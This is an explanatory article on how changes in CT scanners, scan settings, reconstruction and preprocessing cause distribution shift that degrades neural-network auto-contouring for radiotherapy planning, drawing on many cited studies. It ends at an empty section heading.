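# How changes in scanners and scan settings affect automatic contouring in radiotherapy

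## Automatic contouring in radiotherapy and what distribution shift means

Radiotherapy treats cancer by directing high-energy radiation at a tumour. About half of all people with cancer receive it at some point, according to the review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026). The beams also pass through healthy tissue, so planners must decide where the dose should go and where it should stay low. Both decisions depend on outlines of the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan of the patient. In many departments, a trained neural network now produces the first draft of these outlines. When a department replaces its scanner, changes a scan protocol or reconstructs its images differently, the network receives images different from those it was trained on, and its outlines may get worse without any warning.

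### From planning CT to treatment plan

Planning starts with the planning CT, the scan on which staff outline the organs and calculate the dose. The patient is scanned in the position they will hold during treatment. Departments often add MRI or PET to show the tumour better, but CT remains the main modality. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* (De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is because CT brightness is easy to relate to how strongly tissue weakens the beam. Brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at about -1000.

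Clinicians then outline the targets and the organs at risk. The targets are the visible tumour, a larger volume that includes likely microscopic spread, and a margin around that for uncertainty in outlining, positioning and organ motion. The organs at risk are healthy organs near the tumour whose dose must be limited, such as the spinal cord or the salivary glands. Planning software uses the outlines and a list of dose goals to adjust the beams until the target receives enough dose and the organs at risk stay under their limits, as far as the geometry allows. The software applies the spinal cord's limit to whatever voxels (the small boxes that make up a 3D image) lie inside the outline labelled "spinal cord", so if that outline is in the wrong place, the limit protects the wrong tissue.

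Contouring by hand is slow, and experts disagree with one another. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that a single head and neck case can take an expert four hours or more. A contouring model is a trained network that outlines organs on a scan automatically, before the treatment is planned. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, a 2026 head and neck study, ten organs took 21.2 minutes to contour by hand and 0.33 minutes by software. Checking and adjusting the software's outlines brought the total to 9.25 minutes, nearly all of it staff time. For use in England's health service, NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) requires a healthcare professional to review every contour.

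Automatic contouring is already common, though there is no good estimate of how common. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 radiation oncology professionals in the United States, of whom 68 used AI and 60 used it for contouring. They recruited respondents through a mailing list and a conference, and warn that self-selection probably inflates the share of users. In *Contouring in transition*, a 2025 survey of German-speaking countries, about two thirds of 163 respondents reported routine use.

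### How a contouring model labels a scan

Most contouring models are variants of the U-Net, a network that takes the CT as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each organ at every voxel. In the first half, the encoder, small learned filters pass over the image and detect edges and textures. The encoder lowers the resolution in steps, so later filters cover more of the body and detect larger patterns, such as a gland lying behind the jaw. The second half, the decoder, restores the resolution. Skip connections copy fine detail from the encoder to the decoder, which lets the network place a boundary in the right voxel. Voxels whose score for an organ passes a threshold make up that organ's outline. Nikolov and colleagues scored each organ separately because a voxel can belong to both the spinal cord and the spinal canal. Training adjusts the filters until the output matches the reference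 contours, the outlines that experts have drawn or approved, on a large set of past scans.

After training, the filters normally stay fixed. Some models can keep learning from a hospital's new data, but Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* that regulators had not approved these for clinical use. The model therefore stays the same when the department changes its scanners or scan settings. Because the filters respond to local brightness and texture, a change in image noise or sharpness directly affects their output.

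Mirada's DLCExpert became the first deep-learning contouring product with US clearance in 2018. Other commercial tools include Limbus AI, MVision Contour+, Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion, Radformation AutoContour, TheraPanacea and the contouring functions of RaySearch's planning system RayStation. Most of these tools use a U-Net-based design, according to *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning* (Erdur, Rusche and colleagues, 2024). *Clinical evaluation of three deep learning contouring models* (Miovecz, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Mirada, Limbus and MVision on twenty throat cancer patients.

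nnU-Net, a framework that sets its own preprocessing, network depth and training schedule to suit a dataset, is the reference point among open tools. TotalSegmentator, built on nnU-Net, outlined 104 structures on CT in its first version and 117 in a later one. It is not certified as a medical product, so it matters more for research than for treatment. Newer models accept a typed description of what to outline, but they have not displaced the older design for visible organs. Buchner and colleagues report that one such model matched, but did not beat, nnU-Net networks trained separately for each of 72 public datasets. They also find that routine work still relies mostly on networks built for one fixed task and on atlas-based tools, which warp outlines from earlier patients onto the new scan.

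### Measuring how good a contour is

Researchers score a model's outline against the reference contour, and four measures recur. The Dice coefficient (DSC) is the overlap between the two volumes. For a model volume $M$ and a reference volume $R$,

$$\mathrm{DSC} = \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|},$$

which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). HD95 is a distance in millimetres: 95% of the surface-to-surface distances between the two outlines are no larger than it. Surface Dice is the share of the two surfaces, taken together, that lies within a set tolerance of the other one. Added path length is the length of outline that a person would have to redraw to turn the model's contour into an acceptable one.

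DSC is the most widely reported of the four and the easiest to misread, because it depends heavily on organ size. Nikolov and colleagues report that organ volumes in the head range from about 65 mm³ for the cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, to about 1,400,000 mm³ for the brain. As an example, we can treat each organ as a sphere and suppose the model's outline lies 1 mm inside the reference all the way round.

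| Sphere | Radius | Volume missed | DSC | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlea-sized | 2.5 mm | 78% | 0.36 | 1 mm |
| Walnut-sized gland | 15 mm | 19% | 0.90 | 1 mm |
| Brain-sized | 69.4 mm | 4% | 0.98 | 1 mm |

For a sphere, a small uniform error lowers the DSC by roughly 1.5 times the error divided by the radius. A fall of 0.02 therefore corresponds to an error of about 1 mm all round the brain, but only about 0.03 mm round the cochlea, which is far too small for a clinician to see or correct. An average DSC over many organs mixes these cases. Nikolov and colleagues argue that the error in millimetres is what matters for treatment, whatever the size of the organ.

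Nikolov and colleagues introduced surface Dice partly for this reason. In the example, surface Dice is 1 for all three spheres if the tolerance is above 1 mm and 0 for all three if it is below, so the score can depend heavily on the tolerance chosen. They set the tolerance for each organ at the 95th percentile of the distances between experienced oncologists' outlines. A score of 0.95 then means that about 5% of the surface is further off than experts' outlines usually are from one another. HD95 can give the same value for a slight misalignment everywhere and for one larger local error, even though the two need very different amounts of correction.

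Buchner and colleagues cite a study by Vaassen and colleagues that compared these measures with the time spent correcting contours of chest organs in 20 lung cancer patients. Added path length correlated most strongly with correction time (R = 0.87), followed by surface Dice (-0.69) and the Hausdorff distance (0.64), while DSC correlated much more weakly (-0.32). The sample was small, and added path length was a poor guide to the share of time saved relative to manual contouring (-0.38). Still, a small change in DSC alone is weak evidence that a contour has become better or worse in any way a clinic would notice.

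### Distribution shift, written out

Every one of these scores compares two outlines, and a person drew or approved one of them. A score can therefore fall because the model's outline moved or because the reference did. To keep such causes apart it helps to write down where the data come from. Let $z$ be the patient's anatomy, implants included, and let $s$ be the scan settings: the scanner, the protocol, and the reconstruction kernel, which is the filter that sets how sharp or smooth a CT image is. The image is then

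$$x = A(z, s) + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ stands for the whole imaging process and $\varepsilon$ for random noise. The reference contour is

$$y = C(z, h),$$

where $h$ stands for the clinicians' habits, such as which guideline they follow or at which slice they stop outlining the oesophagus. Training picks a model $f$ that keeps the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(f(A(z,s)+\varepsilon),\; C(z,h)\big)\big]$$

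low over the mix of patients, settings and habits in the training data, with $\ell$ measuring the mismatch between two outlines. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of images and reference contours in use differs from the one in training: $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. A low average error on the old mix gives no guarantee for the new one. Shift is a property of a whole stream of scans. A single scan unlike the training scans is an out-of-distribution case, and one can turn up on any ordinary day without a shift.

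Since $x$ and $y$ depend on three ingredients, the distribution can move in three ways. The distinction goes back to Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, who split the data into a chain of causes. Anatomy gives rise to the image, and the image gives rise to the annotation:

$$P(x,y,z) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x).$$

| Kind of shift | What changes | Factor affected | Examples |
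|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | scan settings $s$ | image given anatomy | new scanner, sharper kernel |
| Population shift | anatomy $z$ | anatomy | older patients, more hip implants |
| Contouring-practice shift ("annotation shift" in Castro and colleagues) | habits $h$ | contour given image | new guideline, less experienced staff |

In their last factor, the contour depends on the image and not directly on the anatomy. They test this by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, and for a hand-drawn outline it clearly could. A contouring model therefore learns to reproduce what annotators draw, which is not quite the same as the true anatomy. This also makes $C(z,h)$ a simplification. If a smoother kernel blurs the edge of a gland, the clinician's contour may move along with the model's, in which case the acquisition shift changes both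 of the contours being compared.

The three kinds of shift call for different responses. Under acquisition shift, the voxel values differ but the anatomy does not, so the model's contour can change even though the correct one has not. Matching the new images to the old ones may help. Under population shift, the relation between image and contour still holds. Castro and colleagues point out that a good predictor in principle carries over unchanged, provided the training data covered the kinds of anatomy seen in the new patients. If they did not, the model's accuracy is not guaranteed. Contouring-practice shift lowers the score without changing the images or the model's output, so inspecting the incoming scans cannot reveal the cause. The remedy may be the tedious work of redrawing or recalibrating the reference contours.

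### Why the three are hard to tell apart

A hospital's archive holds images and contours but not $z$ itself, so a run of poor scores is compatible with any of the three explanations. In practice, the causes tend to occur together. A second hospital has different scanners, patients and contouring rules, and a new scanner may come into service in the same month as a new guideline. Castro and colleagues give the example of a prostate model trained on high-resolution research MRI of mostly younger men, then used on scans of older men from ordinary clinical scanners. Because image quality and age change together, the model could wrongly learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

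Patient and scanner effects also interact inside $A(z,s)$. A metal hip is part of the patient, but it causes streaks in the image that look like a scanner fault. A large patient produces a noisier image than a small one at the same settings. Terminology does not settle whether such cases count as patient or scanner differences. The machine-learning term "covariate shift" covers any change in the images that leaves the relation between image and label intact, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, protocols and patient populations together as its causes. Rusanov and colleagues put implants in a separate category from both patient characteristics and imaging differences.

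Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, tried to measure the effect of patients' age and sex while holding other causes steady. They trained nnU-Net models to outline abdominal organs on CT from one sex or one age group and tested them on the other. On the TotalSegmentator data, models trained only on women scored about 6% lower in DSC on men's kidneys than models trained on men. For comparison, they trained models on one public collection and tested them on another, with age and sex matched, and found significant losses of 5 to 11%. A change of patients can therefore lower accuracy by the same order of magnitude as a combined change of scanner, site and type of study, so a drop between two hospitals often has causes other than the scanner.

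Some of their results showed the opposite. Models trained only on men did slightly better than models trained on women on the left kidneys of women in the second collection, AMOS. Čevora and colleagues suspect that the variety of the training organs matters, rather than the patients' sex as such. They matched scanner type, site and study type as closely as the records allowed, but still call isolating a single variable a "near-impossible task" because many of the relevant factors are unknown or unreported.

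Careful study design can rule out some of the possible causes. Nikolov and colleagues trained on 663 scans from one London hospital and tested on 24 from other sites, but had experts outline the test scans under the same written definitions, which removes most of the contouring-practice shift. The model came within five percentage points of trained radiographers in surface Dice on 19 of 21 organs. It did worse on the brainstem and the right lens, but because scanners and patients had both changed, the study can't show whether either was the cause. Isolating acquisition shift requires a stricter design, in which the same patient's raw scan data are reconstructed in two ways and both images share one reference contour. Then $z$ and $h$ stay fixed, and any change in the model's outline comes from $s$.

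## How scan settings change the image the model receives

Scan settings affect the image at two stages, measurement and reconstruction. Tube voltage, tube current, contrast agent and detector type change what the scanner measures. Slice thickness, field of view, kernel and reconstruction method mostly change how a computer reconstructs the image from those measurements, so a department can vary them later using the same raw data. The contouring software then resamples and rescales the image before the network processes it. This step removes some differences almost completely but keeps others, so a small change in HU can harm contouring more than a large one.

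### Tube voltage and the Hounsfield scale

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient from many angles and measures how much of the beam comes out. From these measurements a computer estimates the attenuation coefficient $\mu$ of each voxel, meaning how strongly it weakens the beam per centimetre, and compares it with water:

$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}}.$$

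Water and air keep almost the same CT numbers at any tube voltage. The CT numbers of other materials can change, because attenuation depends on photon energy. A lower voltage produces lower-energy photons, which heavier atoms, such as the calcium in bone or the iodine in contrast agent, absorb especially well.

*Scanner and kVp dependence of measured CT numbers* gives typical ranges for a standard test object, or phantom. Its bone-like insert measures 940 to 1000 HU at 120 kV and 1280 to 1340 HU at 80 kV on GE scanners, and roughly 100 HU less at both voltages on Siemens scanners. In pig and cow specimens, *X-ray attenuation of bone, soft and adipose tissue in CT* found no real change in soft tissue between 70 and 140 kV. Fat measured -39 to -89 HU at 120 kV and dropped strongly at lower voltages. A low-voltage protocol therefore increases the difference in CT number between an organ and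 the fat around it.

### Tube current and noise

Tube current sets how many photons the tube emits. It leaves the average HU of a tissue almost alone and changes the noise, the random spread of voxel values around that average. Photon counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of their size, so four times as many photons halve the relative error. A higher dose $D$ and a thicker slice $T$ both put more photons behind each voxel. For filtered back-projection, the classic reconstruction method, the standard deviation of the noise follows

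$$\sigma \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{D\,T}}.$$

Halving the dose and the slice thickness together leaves a quarter of the photons, and the noise doubles.

Monnin, Sfameni and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal slice thickness for object detection with longitudinal partial volume effects*, tested this rule on a 20 cm phantom. They found that noise was inversely proportional to the product of dose and slice thickness raised to the power 0.505, close to the predicted 0.5. By their fit, a dose of 24.5 mGy with 2.5 mm slices gives noise of about 8 HU, and halving both gives about 16 HU. Noise depends less strongly on dose and thickness with iterative reconstruction, a newer family of methods. For a model-based iterative method, the exponent was only 0.229, so halving both would raise the noise by about 37%.

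Tube voltage also affects noise. *Quality control of CT systems by automated monitoring of key performance indicators* reports that dose varies with roughly the 2.6th power of tube voltage. Lowering the voltage from 120 to 100 kV at the same current therefore cuts the dose by 38% and, by the square-root rule, raises the noise by about 27%. Patient size affects noise even more. Water has an attenuation coefficient $\mu$ of about 0.18 per cm at 120 kV, so every extra 4 cm of tissue stops about half of the remaining photons.

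Modern scanners therefore adjust the tube current automatically, using a quick preliminary image of the patient. On GE scanners, the operator sets a "noise index", and the scanner varies the current along the body, and optionally around it, to keep the noise near that level. *Evaluation of Image Noise from Computed Tomography in an Organ-Specific Anthropomorphic Phantom* (McCullum, Zarei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the index controls noise in an adult-sized phantom with model organs. The phantom was scanned twice at each of eleven settings, and noise was measured from the difference between the two scans. Raising the index from 5 to 30 cut the average current from 690 to 12 mA. Noise rose proportionally less than the index, and at a different rate in each organ. The measure also picks up some variation at organ edges, and the study used a single scanner and phantom. Still, two departments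 with the same noise index may have different noise in the liver or the spinal cord.

Noise probably matters less for large organs, where a model can use many voxels. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) found that contours at simulated low doses were steadier for the liver and lungs than for a single vertebra.

### Slice thickness, field of view and pixel size

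A voxel that contains two tissues takes the average of their values, weighted by volume. Suppose a slice is half optic nerve at 40 HU and half fat at -100 HU:

$$0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -30 \text{ HU}.$$

No tissue there has a value of -30 HU. The value comes from the partial-volume effect, which depends on where the slices fall. If a nerve 3 mm thick runs parallel to 5 mm slices and lies entirely inside one, it fills 60% of that slice, which reads -16 HU. If it straddles two slices equally, it fills 30% of each, and both read -58 HU. Moving the patient by a few millimetres could therefore change the nerve's brightness by 42 HU with every setting unchanged.

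Monnin and colleagues calculated how much contrast short rods in a uniform background lose on average. A 3 mm rod keeps 99% of its contrast in 1.25 mm slices, 77% in 2.5 mm slices and 49% in 5 mm slices. Their measurements agreed with the calculation except for the 3 mm rod in 5 mm slices, where the contrast was up to 50% lower than calculated, for reasons they could not explain. Thinner slices restore contrast but add noise. Monnin and colleagues found that, with filtered back-projection and non-overlapping slices, the best compromise for seeing an object is a slice about three quarters as thick as the object. No single slice thickness is therefore ideal for both the optic nerve and the liver.

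The same averaging occurs on a larger scale in the lungs, where thick slices mix air with vessel and airway walls. *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification* found that the median lung value rose by about 7.8 HU per millimetre of slice thickness, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.40).

The field of view sets the pixel size, because the computer usually divides it into 512 by 512 pixels. A 600 mm field gives 1.17 mm pixels, and a 300 mm field gives 0.59 mm pixels. Smaller pixels can show finer detail if the detector and kernel can resolve it, but they tend to be noisier. A small field can also cut off the patient's skin or arms, which a network may use to locate an organ.

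### Kernels and reconstruction methods

Filtered back-projection spreads each measurement back along the path of the beam and adds up the results from all angles. Back-projection alone gives a blurred image, so the computer first applies a filter to the measurements to strengthen fine detail. The kernel sets how much the filter strengthens that detail. The operator selects the kernel, usually from a list of kernels designed for tasks such as viewing soft tissue or bone, as *Radiation dosimetry changes in radiotherapy treatment plans for adult patients* explains.

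A simplified one-dimensional example shows the effect of the choice. A row of voxels jumps from fat at -100 HU to nerve at 40 HU, and each voxel is replaced with a weighted sum of itself and its two neighbours.

| Weights | Fat away from edge | Fat at edge | Nerve at edge | Nerve away from edge | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | -100 | -65 | 5 | 40 | × 0.61 |
| No filter (0, 1, 0) | -100 | -100 | 40 | 40 | × 1 |
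| Sharp (-0.25, 1.5, -0.25) | -100 | -135 | 75 | 40 | × 1.54 |

The weights add up to 1, so uniform regions keep their HU. What changes is the shape of the edge and the amount of noise, and the early filters of a contouring network respond to both. (The noise column assumes that each voxel's noise is independent. In a real CT image neighbouring voxels share noise, which gives it a visible grain, and the kernel changes that grain too.)

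Changing the reconstruction kernel can leave the average HU of soft tissue almost unchanged, so a check of that average could miss the change. *Impact of computed tomography (CT) reconstruction kernels on radiotherapy dose calculation* compared twelve kernels on one Siemens scanner and found nearly the same HU in most inserts of a radiotherapy phantom, with differences of 30 to 55 HU only at the lowest and highest densities. In patients, *The Impact of Sources of Variability on Parametric Response Mapping* found that sharp kernels widened the range of HU in the lung and shifted the HU of air, but hardly changed the HU of blood in the aorta.

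Iterative reconstruction starts with an initial image, simulates the measurements it would produce, and corrects it until the simulated and real measurements agree, with a penalty that limits noise. Deep-learning reconstruction uses a network that the manufacturer trained to produce images with less noise. Neither changes average soft-tissue brightness much. In a comparison on chest CT, *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality* reported an average muscle brightness of about 52 HU with both methods. Noise in muscle was also 52 HU with both at the deep-learning method's standard setting, but fell to about 20 HU at its smoothest setting, so the strength setting affected noise more than the choice of method did.

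The noise reduction also varies within one image. McCullum and colleagues reconstructed the same raw data with GE's iterative and deep-learning methods. Deep learning lowered the noise most in the liver. In the spinal cord, it had an advantage only at noise indices above 11 and was slightly worse at low indices.

*Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction* (Meier, Somasundaram and Brady, 2026) compared two such products with filtered back-projection at twelve dose levels. It measured sharpness as the fineness of detail at which the image keeps half of an object's contrast. At about 16 mGy, GE's TrueFidelity raised sharpness by 4 to 15%, while Canon's PIQE changed it by between -21% and +84%, depending on the kernel. As the dose fell, TrueFidelity stayed fairly stable, but PIQE lost sharpness and its noise became coarser. Part of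 PIQE's gain may come from its 1024 by 1024 pixel images, since Canon offers filtered back-projection only at 512 by 512. Cutting the dose on the Canon system changes noise, grain and sharpness together, so testing a contouring model at one dose does not establish how well it works at another.

How much each setting matters depends on the task. *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials* (2026) simulated 63 patients and calculated how easily an observer could detect a lesion. Cutting the tube current from 150 to 25 mAs lowered detectability by 60%, halving the image matrix from 1024 to 512 lowered it by 34%, and switching from a smooth to a sharp kernel lowered it by 32%. Slice thickness had a smaller effect. Spotting a small lesion in noise is different from tracing a kidney, so this ranking may not hold for contouring.

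### Metal, contrast agent and newer detectors

A metal implant stops so many photons that measurements through it carry little information, and their errors appear as bright and dark streaks in the reconstructed image. Metal-artefact reduction typically identifies the affected raw measurements, replaces them with estimates from neighbouring ones, reconstructs the image and adds the metal back. This removes much of the streaking but can blur tissue beside the implant or create fainter streaks, so turning the correction on or off is an acquisition shift. Streaks mostly stay in the slices that contain the metal, so a hip implant can degrade the image of the bladder without affecting the kidneys.

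Contrast agent causes some of the largest changes in soft tissue. Blood measures about 40 HU without it. Jin, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 20 contrast-enhanced scans for *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models*. The heart region in those scans averaged 139 HU, and individual patients ranged from 87 to 202 HU. The value depends on the amount of iodine, the delay between injection and scan, and the tube voltage. Contrast also changes which tissues look alike. Blood and heart muscle are almost the same brightness without iodine, but adding it can make the blood in the chambers stand out clearly.

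Dual-energy CT measures the patient with two X-ray spectra, or with a detector that separates low-energy from high-energy photons. Software can then estimate the iodine in each voxel and subtract it (a virtual unenhanced image), or calculate the image that photons of a single energy would produce (a virtual monoenergetic image). These images look like ordinary CT, but their HU depend on each manufacturer's calculation. In *Robustness of radiomics features of virtual unenhanced and virtual monoenergetic images*, Zhong, Pan and colleagues (2023) scanned one phantom with ten combinations of scanner and voltage setting. HU varied by less than 10% between combinations for 11 of 16 inserts in monoenergetic images at 70 keV, but for only 3 of 16 in virtual unenhanced images. They also computed 94 measures of brightness and texture. About 92% of these were repeatable when the same scanner repeated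 the scan, but only 11 to 15% varied by less than 10% between combinations, which shows that most of the variation came from the equipment and its software. However, percentage variation exaggerates small differences near 0 HU, and a contouring network doesn't use these particular measures.

Photon-counting detectors register photons one at a time and sort them by energy, whereas conventional detectors add up the energy of all the photons that arrive. This suppresses electronic noise, allows smaller detector elements and provides energy information from ordinary scans. Departments that switch to a photon-counting scanner often change other settings at the same time. In *Radiation dose and signal-to-noise ratio in pediatric head CT*, for example, the photon-counting images had 1.5 mm slices and the conventional ones 1.0 mm. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of slice thickness,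 so the thicker slices alone would lower it by 18%, and the comparison had to correct for this difference.

### What preprocessing cancels and what it passes on

Contouring software usually begins by resampling every scan to a fixed voxel size. Jin and colleagues used 2 mm cubes, and both head and neck tools tested in *Impact of slice thickness, pixel size, and CT dose on the performance* (Huang, Rhee and colleagues, 2021) used voxels of 0.98 × 0.98 × 2.5 mm. An organ then spans about the same number of voxels whatever the scan's original voxel size. Resampling also discards detail finer than the grid, which removes part of the difference between pixel sizes and between kernels. That may be one reason Jin and colleagues found no significant effect of kernel, slice thickness or field of view on their models.

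Resampling cannot add detail that the scan did not capture. Suppose three 5 mm slices across a boundary between fat and nerve have values of -100 HU (fat), -30 HU and 40 HU (nerve). Linear interpolation to 2.5 mm spacing gives -100, -65, -30, 5 and 40 HU, so three of the five slices now have values between fat and nerve. A scan with real 2.5 mm slices would have at most one such slice at a flat boundary. Resampling therefore compensates better for a change to thinner slices than for a change to thicker ones.

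Resampling can also add differences of its own. A new slice midway between two old ones averages them, which cuts independent noise to 71% of its original level, while a new slice that coincides with an old one keeps all of it. The noise level can then alternate from slice to slice in a pattern that depends on the original spacing. Huang and colleagues point out that programs also differ in where they place the origin of the image, so resampling can shift the slices slightly.

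Next, the software clips the intensities and rescales them. With a window from -160 to 240 HU, everything below -160 becomes 0, everything above 240 becomes 1, and values in between become

$$u = \frac{\mathrm{HU} + 160}{400}.$$

The table applies this to changes from earlier in the section, using the middle of each range for the phantom inserts.

| Change | HU before and after | Network input before and after |
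|---|---|---|
| Bone-like insert, 120 to 80 kV (GE) | 970 → 1310 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Polyethylene insert, close to fat, 120 to 80 kV | -92 → -125 | 0.17 → 0.09 |
| Slice of optic nerve, now half fat | 40 → -30 | 0.50 → 0.33 |
| Blood, with contrast agent | 40 → 139 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Noise, dose and slice thickness both halved | 8 → 16 | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The largest change, 340 HU for the bone-like insert, disappears from the model's input. The 99 HU rise in blood shifts the input by a quarter of its full range. A wider window, such as one used for outlining bone, would preserve more of the bone change but make the other changes smaller in the input.

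A narrow window makes soft tissue easier to tell apart but also magnifies its noise. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, trained the same U-Net to outline the liver with and without a window of -60 to 160 HU. The window raised the DSC on clean scans from 0.81 to 0.91, but it also made the model lose more accuracy when scans were degraded. Under simulated CT noise, the weighted average fall in DSC was 0.22 with the window and 0.12 without it. Under streaks from simulated steel rods in the spine, the fall was 0.16 with the window and 0.11 without it. Clipping values outside the window probably contributes to this. Fat at -100 HU lies below the window, so it becomes a uniform 0 in a clean scan. With noise of 40 HU, about 16% of those voxels rise above -60 HU and appear as bright specks.

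The model's input also depends on whether the scaling values come from the training data or from each scan. nnU-Net, the open framework, clips CT at percentiles of the training data, so it scales every new scan the same way. Fixed scaling keeps the physical meaning of HU and passes a real shift in HU on to the network. Scaling each scan by its own values cancels a uniform offset but lets one object affect the whole image. Suppose a program maps each scan's minimum to 0 and its maximum to 1. In a scan from -1000 to 1500 HU, blood at 40 HU becomes 0.42. If a metal implant raises the maximum to 3071 HU, the top of the usual 12-bit scale, the same blood becomes 0.26.

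Even after preprocessing, an image contains clear traces of the scanner and its settings. Wasserthal, Cyriac and colleagues (2026), in *Extending TotalSegmentator*, trained a network on 57,291 CT examinations to predict facts about the patient and the scan. They resampled every image to 2 mm, clipped it and normalised it with fixed values. On 501 test scans, the network identified the scanner's manufacturer almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect) and estimated tube voltage with an average error of 5.6 kV. It could also estimate kernel sharpness and noise. The test scans came from the same hospital as the training scans, so the network may partly have recognised particular machines or their tables. A contouring model also doesn't necessarily use these traces.

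### Why training data and network design matter

If every training scan has the same reconstruction kernel, a filter that matches that kernel's exact edge profile lowers the training error with no visible drawback. When the training scans include many kernels and noise levels, such a filter fails on some of them, so the model tends to learn patterns that hold across settings.

Changes in pixel size and dose affected Huang and colleagues' atlas-based tool more than their convolutional network, and they suggest that the network's more varied training data explains the difference. The network was trained on scans from 3,495 patients, with pixels of 0.53 to 1.37 mm and a twelvefold range of dose, while the atlas-based tool relied on 12 scans with much narrower ranges. This explanation is plausible, but the two tools work so differently that the comparison can't isolate the effect of training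 variety.

Augmentation alters training images at random to make them more varied. In the nnU-Net recipe that Highton and colleagues used, each image had a 15% chance of added noise, and the same chance of smoothing, rescaling or a brightness change. These alterations roughly imitate a lower tube current, a softer kernel, a different pixel size and a change in contrast. The added noise is unrealistic because it is independent in each voxel, whereas real CT noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels. On the liver task, the plain U-Net's average fall in DSC was 0.123 without augmentation and 0.128 with it, so the scores don't support Highton and colleagues' claim that augmentation made it more robust to noise. The full nnU-Net's DSC fell by only 0.061, but it also combines several networks and tunes its own settings, so the improvement can't be attributed to augmentation alone. More realistic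 noise doesn't necessarily help either. Highton and colleagues cite an earlier study of lung nodules in which training with physically simulated CT noise worked no better than training with the simple kind.

The type of network may matter as well. Jin and colleagues tested 18 convolutional networks and one with a transformer encoder, and found that contrast agent and added noise harmed the convolutional ones but not, to any significant degree, the transformer. Convolutional filters respond to local brightness and grain, whereas a transformer divides the image into patches and mixes information from all of them through self-attention. The output for patch $i$ is a weighted average over all patches $j$,

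$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $v_j$ describes the content of patch $j$, the product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$, and $d$ is the length of the vectors $q$ and $k$. The network can therefore place a heart chamber partly by its relation to the spine and lungs, even when the chamber's own brightness is unfamiliar. Summarising a whole patch can also average out noise. Jin and colleagues credit self-attention, but they cite work on ordinary photographs for this and did not test the mechanism themselves.

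Results from one transformer are weak evidence about transformers in general. *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection* (Khan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 studies, also found higher scores for transformers and hybrids under varied scan settings. They scored 0.90 to 0.92 on a detection measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for convolutional networks. Those figures come from different studies with different data, and they measure nodule detection rather than organ contouring. The results of Highton and colleagues also suggest caution about generalizing from the type of network, since nnU-Net and the plain U-Net are both convolutional, but the fall under noise was twice as large in one as in the other.

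### MRI and cone-beam CT

MRI has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale. The brightness of a tissue depends on the timing of the radio pulses, the receiving coils and the scanner's internal scaling, so the same muscle can have a value of 300 on one scanner and 900 on another. Software therefore has to scale each scan by its own values. Wasserthal and colleagues standardised every MRI scan individually, which usually means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a scanner update multiplies all values by three, the mean and standard deviation also triple, so the standardised values stay the same. This scaling does not correct for uneven brightness across the image or for a different pulse sequence, which can reverse which tissues are bright and which are dark. Highton and colleagues cite two studies in which updates to MRI hardware and software changed the images enough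 to distort measured brain volumes in patients followed over time.

Cone-beam CT uses a flat-panel detector, often on the treatment machine, where staff use it to check the patient's position before a session. In adaptive radiotherapy, they may also revise the plan from the day's image. The wide beam lets much more scattered radiation reach the detector. *Artificial intelligence application in the diagnosis and treatment of bladder cancer* notes that the images have less soft-tissue contrast and more noise than ordinary CT. Their HU values are also less reliable. In *Evaluation of the quality of CT-like images*, water measured -8 to -22 HU on a flat-panel system in an interventional suite and 0 HU on a conventional scanner. With the window used above, an error of 22 HU changes the network's input by only 0.06, and a constant offset of that size would be easy to subtract. Scatter is harder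 to remove because it shades some parts of the image more than others.

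## What happens when one scan setting is changed at a time

To measure how far a model's outlines move when a scan setting changes, researchers reconstruct one patient's raw data several times, changing a single setting each time, and run the contouring model on every version. This works well for slice thickness, pixel size, kernel and reconstruction method, but less well for dose, which the studies below lowered by simulation. It doesn't work for contrast agent, so researchers have to compare two scans or two groups of patients.

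### Deviation and error

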